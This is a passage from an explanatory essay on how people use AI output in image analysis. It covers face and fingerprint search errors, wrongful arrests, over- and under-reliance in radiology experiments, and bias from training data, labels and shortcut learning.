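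The 23 examiners in the first experiment believed they were doing ordinary casework, so they had no reason to be more careful than usual. Each examiner compared 160 marks, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates, which made 55,200 comparisons in all. About half of the lists contained the matching print, and the researchers varied its position in the list.

Examiners failed to identify 27% of the matching prints, and a print's position in the candidate list made no clear difference overall. When they worked quickly, however, they were more likely to miss a match that was not at the top of the list. They also declared 49 false matches, which clustered on the top two candidates. Of these, 37 were on lists where the examiner had reported more than one match, probably by clicking the wrong button. The other 12 were also mostly near the top.

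Examiners may make more false matches near the top of the list simply because the software puts the most similar prints there. Dror and Wertheim reject this explanation because some false matches occurred on lists where the real match was lower down. But a very similar print might have misled the examiner in any position, so those cases don't rule the explanation out. The second experiment is more useful because it shuffled some of the lists. Its 31 false matches also clustered near the top, but the analysis pooled the shuffled lists with the unshuffled ones.

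Changing the scores had little effect on the examiners' conclusions, just as the scores in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment had little effect on whom people accused. The order of the list probably does affect professionals, at least when they hurry. Some examiners have proposed shuffling the lists and hiding the scores.

These examiners were also far stricter than the volunteers who compared faces. They accepted about 0.09% of the non-matching prints, while Howard's volunteers accepted 25% of the non-matching faces labelled "same person". The examiners' rate was low partly because the database held the prints of only about 3,000 people and would have contained few close lookalikes. In 2004 the FBI searched a database of tens of millions of prints and wrongly matched an American, Brandon Mayfield, to a fingerprint in the Madrid bombing investigation. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better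 AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, report that the review of the error cited both confirmation bias and the unusual similarity of the prints.

### "A person confirmed the match"

Police forces and software companies can answer worries about false matches by pointing out that a person checks every result. That check can verify a match only if the culprit is among the candidates and the reviewer can tell the culprit from a lookalike. The reviewer must also judge without being swayed by the AI output and have some evidence that the software did not use.

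The software can return the culprit only if the culprit is in the database. Suppose, for illustration, that police search 10 million faces with software that makes one false match per million comparisons. Suppose also that the culprit has a 50% chance of being in the database and, if there, a 95% chance of being returned. The software would then return the culprit in 47.5% of searches and only innocent people in the other 52.5%. Over 1,000 searches, it would return 475 culprits and 10,000 lookalikes, so a candidate picked at random from the lists would be the culprit about 4.5% of the time.

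This result surprises people because one in a million sounds like near certainty. But that figure is the chance that the software will match one particular innocent person, and the search makes 10 million such comparisons. With 250,000 faces and everything else unchanged, there would be one false match in every four searches on average, and a candidate would be the culprit 66% of the time. In practice, a smaller database is also less likely to contain the culprit.

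Reviewers vary widely in how well they tell culprits from lookalikes. The table applies the acceptance rates from the experiments to the same 1,000 searches, assuming the reviewer judges each candidate separately.

| Reviewer | Culprits accepted | Lookalikes accepted | Accepted candidates who are the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 475 | 10,000 | 4.5% |
| Face volunteers, with "same person" label | 342 | 2,500 | 12% |
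| Face volunteers, no label | 333 | 1,900 | 15% |
| As strict as the fingerprint examiners | 345 | 9 | 97% |

The last row shows that human review could work, but nothing in these experiments suggests that people can be that accurate with faces. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which professional face examiners made errors about 30% of the time on simulated searches, even with clearer photographs than police usually have. A search of 10 million faces would also produce closer lookalikes than the pairs in Howard's experiment, so the volunteers might accept even more of them.

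Removing the label's influence raises the share of accepted people who are culprits only from 12% to 15%. An unbiased reviewer with ordinary skill at matching faces would therefore still be wrong about most of the people they accepted. In this example, the number of lookalikes causes more errors than the cognitive bias does.

The reviewer usually has no new evidence either. The software and the reviewer look at the same two photographs, and Howard and colleagues point out that similar facial features may mislead both. Dror and Wertheim argue that fingerprint examiners should demand a closer match when a suspect came from a search of millions of prints, because the resemblance is the only reason that person is a suspect. If detectives already suspected someone for other reasons, a close resemblance would be new evidence.

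The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a reviewer who seems to have looked closely and still been wrong. In a watch theft case, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates. She explained in a deposition, "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips". These features showed that he could be the thief, but they would be strong evidence only if few other men in the database shared them, and the software had selected the candidates because they looked like the thief. Detroit police wrongly arrested Williams, partly because of her finding.

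### Why a witness adds little

Police often show a witness the candidate's photograph in a line-up with pictures of other people, called fillers. This looks like an independent check because the witness saw the criminal and has not seen the software's results.

A line-up works best when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to appearance. If that suspect is innocent, they should look no more like the criminal than the fillers do, and a witness who picks one of six photographs will choose them about one time in six. If the witness would pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time, choosing the suspect multiplies the odds of guilt by 3.6 (0.6 divided by 1/6).

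Even an innocent suspect from a face search looks like the culprit, because the software selects for resemblance. If a witness would pick such an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.2. In the database example, this raises the chance that the suspect is the culprit from 4.5% to 5.4%, compared with 15% for a suspect of ordinary appearance with the same initial chance of guilt. If the witness can't tell the lookalike from the culprit, the line-up provides no evidence about whether the suspect is guilty.

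The 50% is another assumption, but the psychologist Gary Wells, who studies eyewitness errors, described the same problem to The Washington Post. He said the software may find someone so similar that many people could not see a difference, and added, "Of course they're going to pick him."

Evidence that does not depend on appearance is far more useful. Suppose phone records place every culprit at the scene, but place only one in 1,000 innocent candidates there. Of the 10,475 candidates, the records would implicate the 475 culprits and about ten others, so 98% of those implicated would be guilty. When federal investigators used face recognition after the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, they also collected phone location data, social media posts and other evidence.

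The case of Christopher Gatlin shows how weak a confirmation can be. After two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, a detective used software to compare a blurred image of one attacker, whose hood and surgical mask hid part of his face, with more than 250,000 mug shots. The software returned several people, including Gatlin. Eight months after the attack, officers showed six photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. He discarded Gatlin's picture and pointed to another man. A detective kept asking questions, and the guard wavered and eventually chose Gatlin.

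The guard's choice was the only evidence against Gatlin when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later ruled that the identification could not be used in court, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The detective's prompting is enough to explain the guard's choice, so the case does not test Wells's argument about lookalikes, but it shows how the officers' belief in a match can influence a witness who has never seen the software's output.

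### Counting the wrongful arrests

The Post found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face recognition match without any independent evidence. It identified 75 departments that use the software, of which 40 shared records and 23 gave enough detail to judge. The 15 are nearly two-thirds of those 23 departments, which may not be typical of US police.

It also counted at least eight wrongful arrests. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) describes the eight people as arrested solely on the basis of face recognition, but this leaves out the human confirmations. A witness had identified Gatlin, and a probation officer had identified Alonzo Sawyer under pressure from police. The software correctly identified another of the eight, Jason Vernau, in a video from a Miami bank, but he was cashing a genuine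 cheque, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip.

Yu and Wessler later listed 14 people in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has represented two of the 14. Their list covers false matches, so it leaves out Vernau, but it appears to include the Post's other seven cases. Of the seven additional arrests, four took place before the Post published its count and three later in 2025. Adding Vernau gives 15 people whom police wrongly arrested after a face search, whether or not the software was at fault.

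The additional cases include Robert Dillon, arrested in August 2024 on a warrant obtained by police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, and Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 for police in Fargo, North Dakota. Both lived far from the crimes, and according to Yu and Wessler, police appear not to have checked whether they could have been in the area. Evidence against the match was easy to find in other cases too. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and in the New York case, Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect.

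Kimberlee Williams's case shows how a match can seem more reliable as people pass it on. A bank investigator sent a picture of a woman who had made fraudulent withdrawals in Maryland to a national email list. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The investigator told police in one county that face recognition had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's investigation. Detectives compared the photographs and thought the women looked similar, but they did not check where Williams had been, and she spent six months in jail.

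Yu and Wessler say that in at least seven of the 14 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up that followed a face search. In others, including Kimberlee Williams's, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the photographs. This is consistent with the experiments, but the cases can't show how much of the error was due to confirmation bias. Officers may also have been hurried or careless, and police arrested innocent people because of mistaken witnesses long before face recognition. Most of those arrested were Black, and false-match rates that differ by race may be part of the reason.

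The list is almost certainly incomplete, and no one can calculate an error rate from it. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after face recognition linked them to a crime, and that many never learned it had been used. A defendant who does not know about the search cannot ask how many other possible matches it returned.

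## Rejecting correct AI output, and how well the pair performs

The detectives in those wrongful arrests gave a face match too much weight, but image readers can also give too little weight to correct AI output. For example, a radiologist might dismiss a box the software drew around a real tumour because the last 20 boxes were false alarms, and so miss the cancer.

Under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, means giving AI output less weight than its reliability and the visible evidence justify. Algorithm aversion is narrower. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines it as a tendency to discard algorithms in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence for relying on them. The term suggests that the cause is distrust of machines, so a reader who ignores human colleagues just as readily is under-relying on the AI but isn't averse to algorithms in particular.

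Rejecting correct AI output can have consequences as bad as those of automation bias. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### Why readers reject good advice

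Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system more after it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. One error should not count for much. If a reader thinks a system is equally likely to be right 95% or 70% of the time, and then sees it make one mistake in 20 images, that record is about 55 times more likely under the higher accuracy. The reader should then be 98% sure that the system is the more accurate one. But AI errors can look absurd to a person, and absurd errors probably damage trust more than subtle ones.

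Frequent false alarms probably also lead readers to reject correct marks, because readers learn that rejecting a mark is usually right. A radiologist who rejected every alert from the German "safety net" would have been right roughly nine times in ten but missed 204 cancers.

Horowitz and Kahn cite an experiment in which self-confidence was the main influence on whether people accepted AI advice, and high confidence could lead them to reject it unfairly. Many readers don't know how accurate they are. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, cite a test in which passport officers' accuracy at matching faces ranged from 57% to 95%. An officer at the bottom of that range who believes they are among the best will often overrule a good system.

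Fear of liability can make radiologists follow an AI's output or reject it. Two of the radiologists who read brain scans said this fear would lead them to follow up marks they doubted. It could also make a radiologist unwilling to accept an AI's all-clear, because a missed disease is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than an unnecessary scan is.

### Distrust moves the error

A simple way to reduce automation bias is to make readers suspicious of everything the AI produces. In the earlier example, a reader who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 95% of the time, and they disagree on 230 of 1,000 images. The AI is right on 190 of those and the reader on 40. Suppose a stern warning halves how often the reader defers to the AI, and the reader can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

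| Reader gives way in | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of disagreements | 32 | 38 | 920 |
| 40% of disagreements | 16 | 114 | 860 |

The warning prevents 16 errors and causes 76, but it would look like a success in an experiment that counted only how many wrong outputs the reader accepted. The reader improves only by becoming more selective, which means deferring to the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

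It is hard to tell whether real training helps people pick out wrong advice or just makes them more suspicious of all advice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

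On the five easier aircraft, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted to this. The description had no connection to how often the advice was right, although the cadets' response to it looks like sensible use of information.

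Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure appears to include people who already agreed with the advice. The analysis has 516 trials, close to the 524 or so expected if it included every trial with AI advice on the five easier aircraft (236 cadets, with advice in four of the nine conditions). The advice should have been correct in about half of these, or 258, and the analysis counts 229 rejections. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so their first answers can't have been wrong in nearly that many trials. Most of the 229 were probably correct first answers that the cadets had no reason to change.

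The experiment therefore does not show whether the cadets, who resisted wrong advice, also rejected more good advice than the public did. They changed their answers less overall, which could mean that they did. But they were also better at the task (the public scored 52% in practice, close to guessing), so they had fewer mistakes to correct.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the same task earlier with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little background relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. If image readers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could turn distrust into overconfidence. However, only 25 of the 9,000 answered the knowledge questions correctly, so "the most background" mainly reflects experience and familiarity rather than tested knowledge. Horowitz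 and Kahn also did not assign people their backgrounds, and people who know more about AI differ in other ways.

### Checking a system that is better than you

Carragher and Hancock measured how much accuracy people lose by rejecting correct output. In five online experiments, members of the British public judged whether each of 84 pairs of photographs showed the same person, then judged another 84 with a computer's answer on screen. Control groups did both halves without help and did not improve, so practice does not explain the results.

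| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" or "different" only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| The same, with a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Less accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Little better than chance | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Wrong only on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

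Every accurate system improved participants' performance, but no group using one did as well as the system alone. In the first row, participants knew that the system was right 97.6% of the time, yet they made about 14 errors on average. The system was wrong on only two pairs, so at least 12 of those errors came from rejecting its correct answers.

The system's accuracy had little effect on how much people improved. Their accuracy rose by about seven or eight percentage points with a system that was 90.5% or 92.9% accurate, and by eight to ten with one that was 97.6% accurate. A border post may therefore benefit less from buying more accurate software than the software's test results suggest, unless officers also change how they use it.

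Participants were not blindly suspicious either. The poor system did not reduce their accuracy, even in a repeat of the experiment where they were told only that it would be right on "most" pairs. They could apparently tell roughly how good a system was, but not which of its answers to doubt. Their accuracy fell when the system was wrong about pairs that at least 89% of people could normally judge correctly, which are the errors a human check should catch.

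Carragher and Hancock based their simulations on a real face recognition system that got every pair right, so they had to change some of its answers to errors. A human check on the real system could therefore only have lowered its accuracy on these photographs. The photographs were fairly clear, and poor surveillance images would give a reviewer more real errors to find. Professionals might also take more care than paid volunteers, although many are no better at matching faces.

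### Two opinions about one X-ray

Radiologists should have an advantage over the face matchers, because they often know things about the patient that the AI does not. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps radiologists and AI perform better together in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's probabilities and with and without the patient's clinical history.

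The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of both opinions was more accurate still. Clinical history made the radiologists' estimates more accurate. AI assistance moved their estimates closer to the AI's but made no difference to their accuracy on average, because it helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did equal harm when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range.

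To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a Bayesian reader, who combines evidence according to the rules of probability. Their model works with odds, the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's output is among patients with the abnormality than among those without it. A Bayesian reader gives the AI's output and their own evidence a weight of 1 each (*b* = *d* = 1), and calculates the ratio only among patients whose images and histories gave the reader the same evidence. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect".

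Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of one to four, and the AI's output is eight times more common among patients who have the abnormality than among those who don't. If the two sources are independent, the odds should rise to two to one, a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would arrive at only 34%.

The radiologists underweighted the AI's output, but the harm came from a second mistake, which was treating that output as independent of what they had seen for themselves. Underweighting alone can't explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a reader gives their own evidence its full weight and adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, they may fail to correct a decision, but any change they do make because of the AI is for the better.

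Suppose that 20% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates a 50% chance of the abnormality, while the AI estimates 30%. The AI has analysed the same shadow, so if it usually estimates 60% for such shadows, 30% suggests that this one is harmless, and the radiologist should become less suspicious. A reader who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence becomes more suspicious instead, because 30% is above the 20% average. In the data, AI estimates between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' probabilities on average, whereas a Bayesian reader's would have fallen.

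Radiologists revised downward when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, which rules out the simplest version of another explanation for this, that they only ever revise upward for fear of liability. But the X-rays were from past patients, so nobody in the experiment could be sued.

The AI in this experiment dates from 2019, so its failure to help is weak evidence of what current software could add. How people weigh a probability is less likely to have changed, and underweighting a better AI would sacrifice more accuracy. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds underweighting in a new experiment, and suggests that people give an AI more weight the more accurate they believe it to be. The weights estimated for the radiologists depend on the assumption that their unaided probabilities capture everything their evidence shares with the AI's. The radiologists' accuracy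 was measured as agreement with five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

Some radiologists used the AI much better than others, and 48% of the radiologists improved with it. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed data from the same 227 people and found that, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. This is consistent with overconfidence leading to under-reliance, but the measure also counts underconfidence as a mismatch.

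### Two years with the same software

Experiments last a few hours, but readers may learn to use AI output over a longer period. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year.

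The fall in rejections could reflect justified confidence or complacency, as could the rise in AI drafts that radiologists approved unedited, so a hospital can't judge its readers only by how often they agree with the AI. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them.

When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, neither radiologists nor the AI found a clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved real clots by then.

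### When a pair beats its better member

A reader may be more accurate with an AI's help but still less accurate than the AI alone. To outperform the AI, the reader must correct its errors more often than they introduce new ones. When there are only two possible answers, this means more than half of the reader's rejections must be right.

The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for a person using it to outperform it. The best face recognition system was wrong on two of 84 face pairs. A participant who caught both errors could reject only one correct answer and still beat the system, but the actual participants rejected at least 12.

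*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to beat both when the people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell which advice to reject. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, so more pairs would now do worse than the AI alone.

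For a hospital that is not allowed to let software diagnose patients unsupervised, the relevant comparison is how well its radiologists do with AI and without it. If radiologists using AI do worse than the AI alone, the hospital is missing an opportunity to improve, but that is no reason to stop using the AI.

Similar arithmetic applies when AI replaces one of two mammogram readers and a person settles disagreements between the AI and the remaining reader. Suppose the AI flags eight cancers that the reader missed, along with 300 healthy women. If the arbitrator rejects four of these cancers, half the benefit is lost. A simulation that assumes perfect arbitration would overstate the AI's benefit to patients.

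### A net gain with losses inside it

MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, provides good evidence that AI can help overall despite these problems. Its final results met the goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading, even though a single radiologist read most of the examinations in the AI group. The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, though that difference could be due to chance.

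Screening with AI also found more cancers. Adding the interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without) to those found at screening gives totals of 7.95 and 6.76. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers about equal in the two groups, so roughly 1.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the double-reading group had not yet been found. Finding such cancers early may save lives, but some may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

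These additional diagnoses also affect the reported rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%, because sensitivity is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found. If both groups had had 6.76 diagnosed cancers per 1,000, with 1.55 of them diagnosed between screens in the AI group, that group's sensitivity would have been 77%. About half of the rise therefore reflects fewer interval cancers, and the other half cancers that had not yet been diagnosed in the other group.

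MASAI and the experiments with wrong AI output can both be right because they measure different things. An experiment such as the one with NHS readers estimates how often readers find a cancer, given that the AI has missed it. A screening trial estimates how many cancers the whole arrangement finds and misses, with the AI making errors at its natural rate. If the AI misses a share *m* of cancers, then

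change in sensitivity = (1 − *m*) × gain on flagged cancers − *m* × loss on missed cancers

The NHS readers lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers that the AI missed. If readers gained 10 points on the cancers it flagged, and it missed 10% of cancers, overall sensitivity would rise by 5.8 points. The gain would disappear if the AI missed about 24%. In the NHS test set it missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%, which would lower sensitivity by 4.7 points. So the same readers with the same habits could look better or worse with AI, depending on how often it missed cancers.

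The formula simplifies the MASAI trial, in which the AI also decided how many radiologists read each examination. The trial can't separate the benefit of that sorting from the effect of the AI's marks on each radiologist's judgement. It also doesn't show that the radiologists used the AI well, because a trial can find a net gain even if radiologists reject many correct marks.

Performance can also improve on average but worsen for some groups of patients. If the AI missed 30% of cancers in women with one type of breast tissue, sensitivity for those women would fall by 2.6 points under the same assumptions.

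## Bias from training images, labels and shortcuts

How much AI output helps or hurts a reader depends on how often the AI is wrong, and many models are wrong more often for some patients, places or cameras than for others. These technical biases can begin in training, when a model learns from images that people or software have labelled.

To train a pneumonia detector, developers collect chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The model is a long calculation that turns the brightness of the pixels into a probability of pneumonia, *p*. The calculation uses adjustable numbers called parameters, about seven million of them in one widely used model. A formula called the loss measures how badly each probability fits the label. If the label is "pneumonia", the usual loss is −ln(*p*), which is 0.11 when *p* is 90% and 2.30 when *p* is 10%. If the label is "no pneumonia", the loss is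 −ln(1 − *p*). For each batch of images, the computer changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and it repeats this many thousands of times. Developers hold back some images to decide when to stop training and others to test the finished model.

A model learns to recognise pneumonia from labelled images, without being given a description of the disease. Training keeps whatever calculation lowers the average loss on those images, so systematic error can enter if the collection leaves out some kinds of image, if the labels are wrong, or if something other than the disease predicts the label. Even a model with none of these faults can fail later, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner.

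### One threshold, unequal errors

A model can apply the same rule to every image and still miss far more targets in one group than in another. Suppose the model marks every image that scores above 1, and scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Group | Average score without a target | Average score with a target | Targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
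| A | 0 | 2 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 69.1% | 15.9% |
| C | −0.5 | 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% |

Out of 1,000 targets in each group, the software misses 159 in group A and 309 in groups B and C. In group B, the model is worse at telling targets from non-targets, perhaps because its training data included few examples from that group. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 for group B would raise the share of targets found to 84.1%, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate to 30.9%. In group C, the model separates targets from non-targets as well as it does in group A, but all the scores are half a point lower, so a threshold of 0.5 would give group C the same error rates as group A. Measuring only the share of targets found would not distinguish group B's problem from group C's.

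An overall result can hide the problem. If 10% of all targets are in group B and the rest are in group A, the software finds 82.6% of all targets, only 1.5 percentage points below its rate for group A alone. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a 2026 review, reports that most studies of models that combine images with other patient data give only overall results.

### Missing patients, places and machines

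*Machine learning for medical imaging* describes dataset bias as a mismatch between the training data and the data on which the model will be used. For example, training data from a population survey may not represent patients referred to a hospital.

Small groups are at a further disadvantage because training lowers the average loss across all images. Suppose 95% of the training images come from group A and 5% from group B, and a change to the parameters would lower the loss by 0.01 in group A and raise it by 0.15 in group B. The overall average would fall by 0.002, so training tends to make the change, even though it harms group B much more than it helps group A.

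Medical image collections often come from a few rich countries. *The role of multimodality* points out that two of the most used chest X-ray collections come largely from the United States, and that UK Biobank, a source of eye images, consists mostly of people of European descent. Collections can also lack images from some makers' scanners. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* cites a kidney MRI model that performed worse on images from other makers' scanners than on images from GE scanners.

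In dermatology, the main concern is skin tone. A model trained mostly on photographs of light skin has had few examples of redness or dark moles on brown skin. The test images usually come from the same clinics as the training images, so they have the same gap. If a test set contains 20 melanomas on dark skin and the model finds 16, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. Even if the model found 90% of melanomas on light skin, this test could not show whether it does worse on dark skin. Testing by other characteristics does not measure this difference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, included skin images in their tests, but they divided the patients by age and sex, not by skin tone.

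Satellite collections can also have gaps because cloud covers some regions for much of the year and analysts label more images of the places that interest them. A model that learned to find houses in European towns may miss houses with mud or thatched roofs, which can look much like the ground around them. Rare military targets are especially hard to sample. If only three launchers of a certain type have ever appeared in satellite images, 100 labelled pictures of them still show only three vehicles, probably in a handful of places. These problems follow from how training works, but the medical studies don't show how large they are in satellite imagery.

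### Sick patients labelled healthy

Developers need a label for every training image but rarely have a biopsy or other definitive test for each one. They often treat one radiologist's opinion, taken from an old report, as the correct answer. If doctors overlooked a disease more often in some patients than in others, the labels contain the same errors.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, tested for under-diagnosis, which means calling a sick patient healthy. They trained models on each of three large American chest X-ray collections and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. The models learned to label diseases such as pneumonia, and to use the label "no finding" for patients with none of the listed diseases. They then measured how often a model gave "no finding" to patients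 who had one of those diseases, using the same threshold for everyone.

In the collection from a Boston hospital, the only one with data on race and insurance, models more often under-diagnosed women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Under-diagnosis rates were often even higher for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The same groups had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models tended to label these patients healthy, like the model in the example of group C, rather than just being less accurate for them.

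The pattern was different in the collection from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the most under-diagnosed patients were men and people over 80. Some subgroups there were very small, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying.

The labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that the reports may contain the same bias as the models. Suppose two groups have equal rates of a disease, but doctors recorded it in 90% of the sick patients in one group and 70% in the other. A model that copied the doctors perfectly would miss 10% of the sick patients in the first group and 30% in the second. Tested against the same reports, it would have a sensitivity of 100% in both groups. The true gaps in the chest X-ray models could therefore be larger than the measured ones. The labelling software may also make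 more mistakes in some groups' reports, and its developers had not checked whether it does.

Even without biased labels, a model can produce the same pattern if a disease is less common in one group. Suppose the evidence in the image is equally clear in both groups, with a *d*′ of 2, and the model classifies a patient as sick when the probability of disease is above 50%. In a group where half of the patients are sick, it would detect 84% of sick patients and raise false alarms for 16% of healthy ones. In a group where 20% are sick, it would need stronger evidence to reach 50%, so it would detect only 62% of sick patients and raise false alarms for 4.5% of healthy ones. A far smaller share of the patients under age 20 were sick, so this probably accounts for some of the age gap.

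Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that equal under-diagnosis rates across groups are desirable even when prevalence differs, because a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy is disadvantaged whatever the reason. This is a good argument about harm, but it does not show whether label errors cause unequal rates.

Which group is worse off also depends on which error rate is measured. In a hypothetical example, a model reads images from 1,000 young patients, 200 of them sick, and 1,000 old patients, 700 of them sick. It calls 30% of the sick young patients healthy, compared with 15% of the sick old patients, so it under-diagnoses the young. It also correctly clears 90% of the healthy young patients and 80% of the healthy old ones. In total, 780 young patients receive "no finding", and 60 of them (8%) are sick. Of the 345 old patients who receive "no finding", 105 (30%) are sick,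 so that result is more likely to be wrong for an old patient. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this reversal in their data for both age and sex. When prevalence differs between groups, no adjustment can make all these error rates equal unless the model is perfect.

Choosing a different label can sometimes avoid an old mistake. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* cites research in which a model learned to predict patients' pain from knee X-rays, which offered a way to reduce unexplained racial differences in pain. Labels made with an AI's help may also contain that AI's errors.

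### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the target. If most training images of missile launchers show deserts bases and most images of ordinary trucks show cities, a model can lower its loss by giving images with sand a higher launcher score. It would do well on test images from the same collection but miss a launcher in a forest.

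The best-known medical example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained one model on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. The table gives its area under the curve, which measures how reliably the model scores images with pneumonia higher than images without it.

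| Test images | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model scored much higher on the mixed images from both hospitals than on images from either hospital alone. In the mixture, identifying the hospital is enough to rank a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia above an NIH patient without it, but this does not help when both patients come from the same hospital. Sorting the mixed images by hospital alone gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from the NIH, and the area for a yes-or-no rule like this is the average of the two percentages.

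Zech and colleagues then found that a model could identify the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps highlighted the small metal markers that technicians place in the corner to show left and right. But the markers were not essential, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. Differences in image processing or compression may have been enough to tell the hospitals apart.

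The shortcut mainly inflated the result on the mixed images (0.931), so the fall to 0.815 in Indiana is less alarming than it looks. The model did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai, and no worse than models trained on images from only one of the two hospitals (0.756 and 0.725). Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise.

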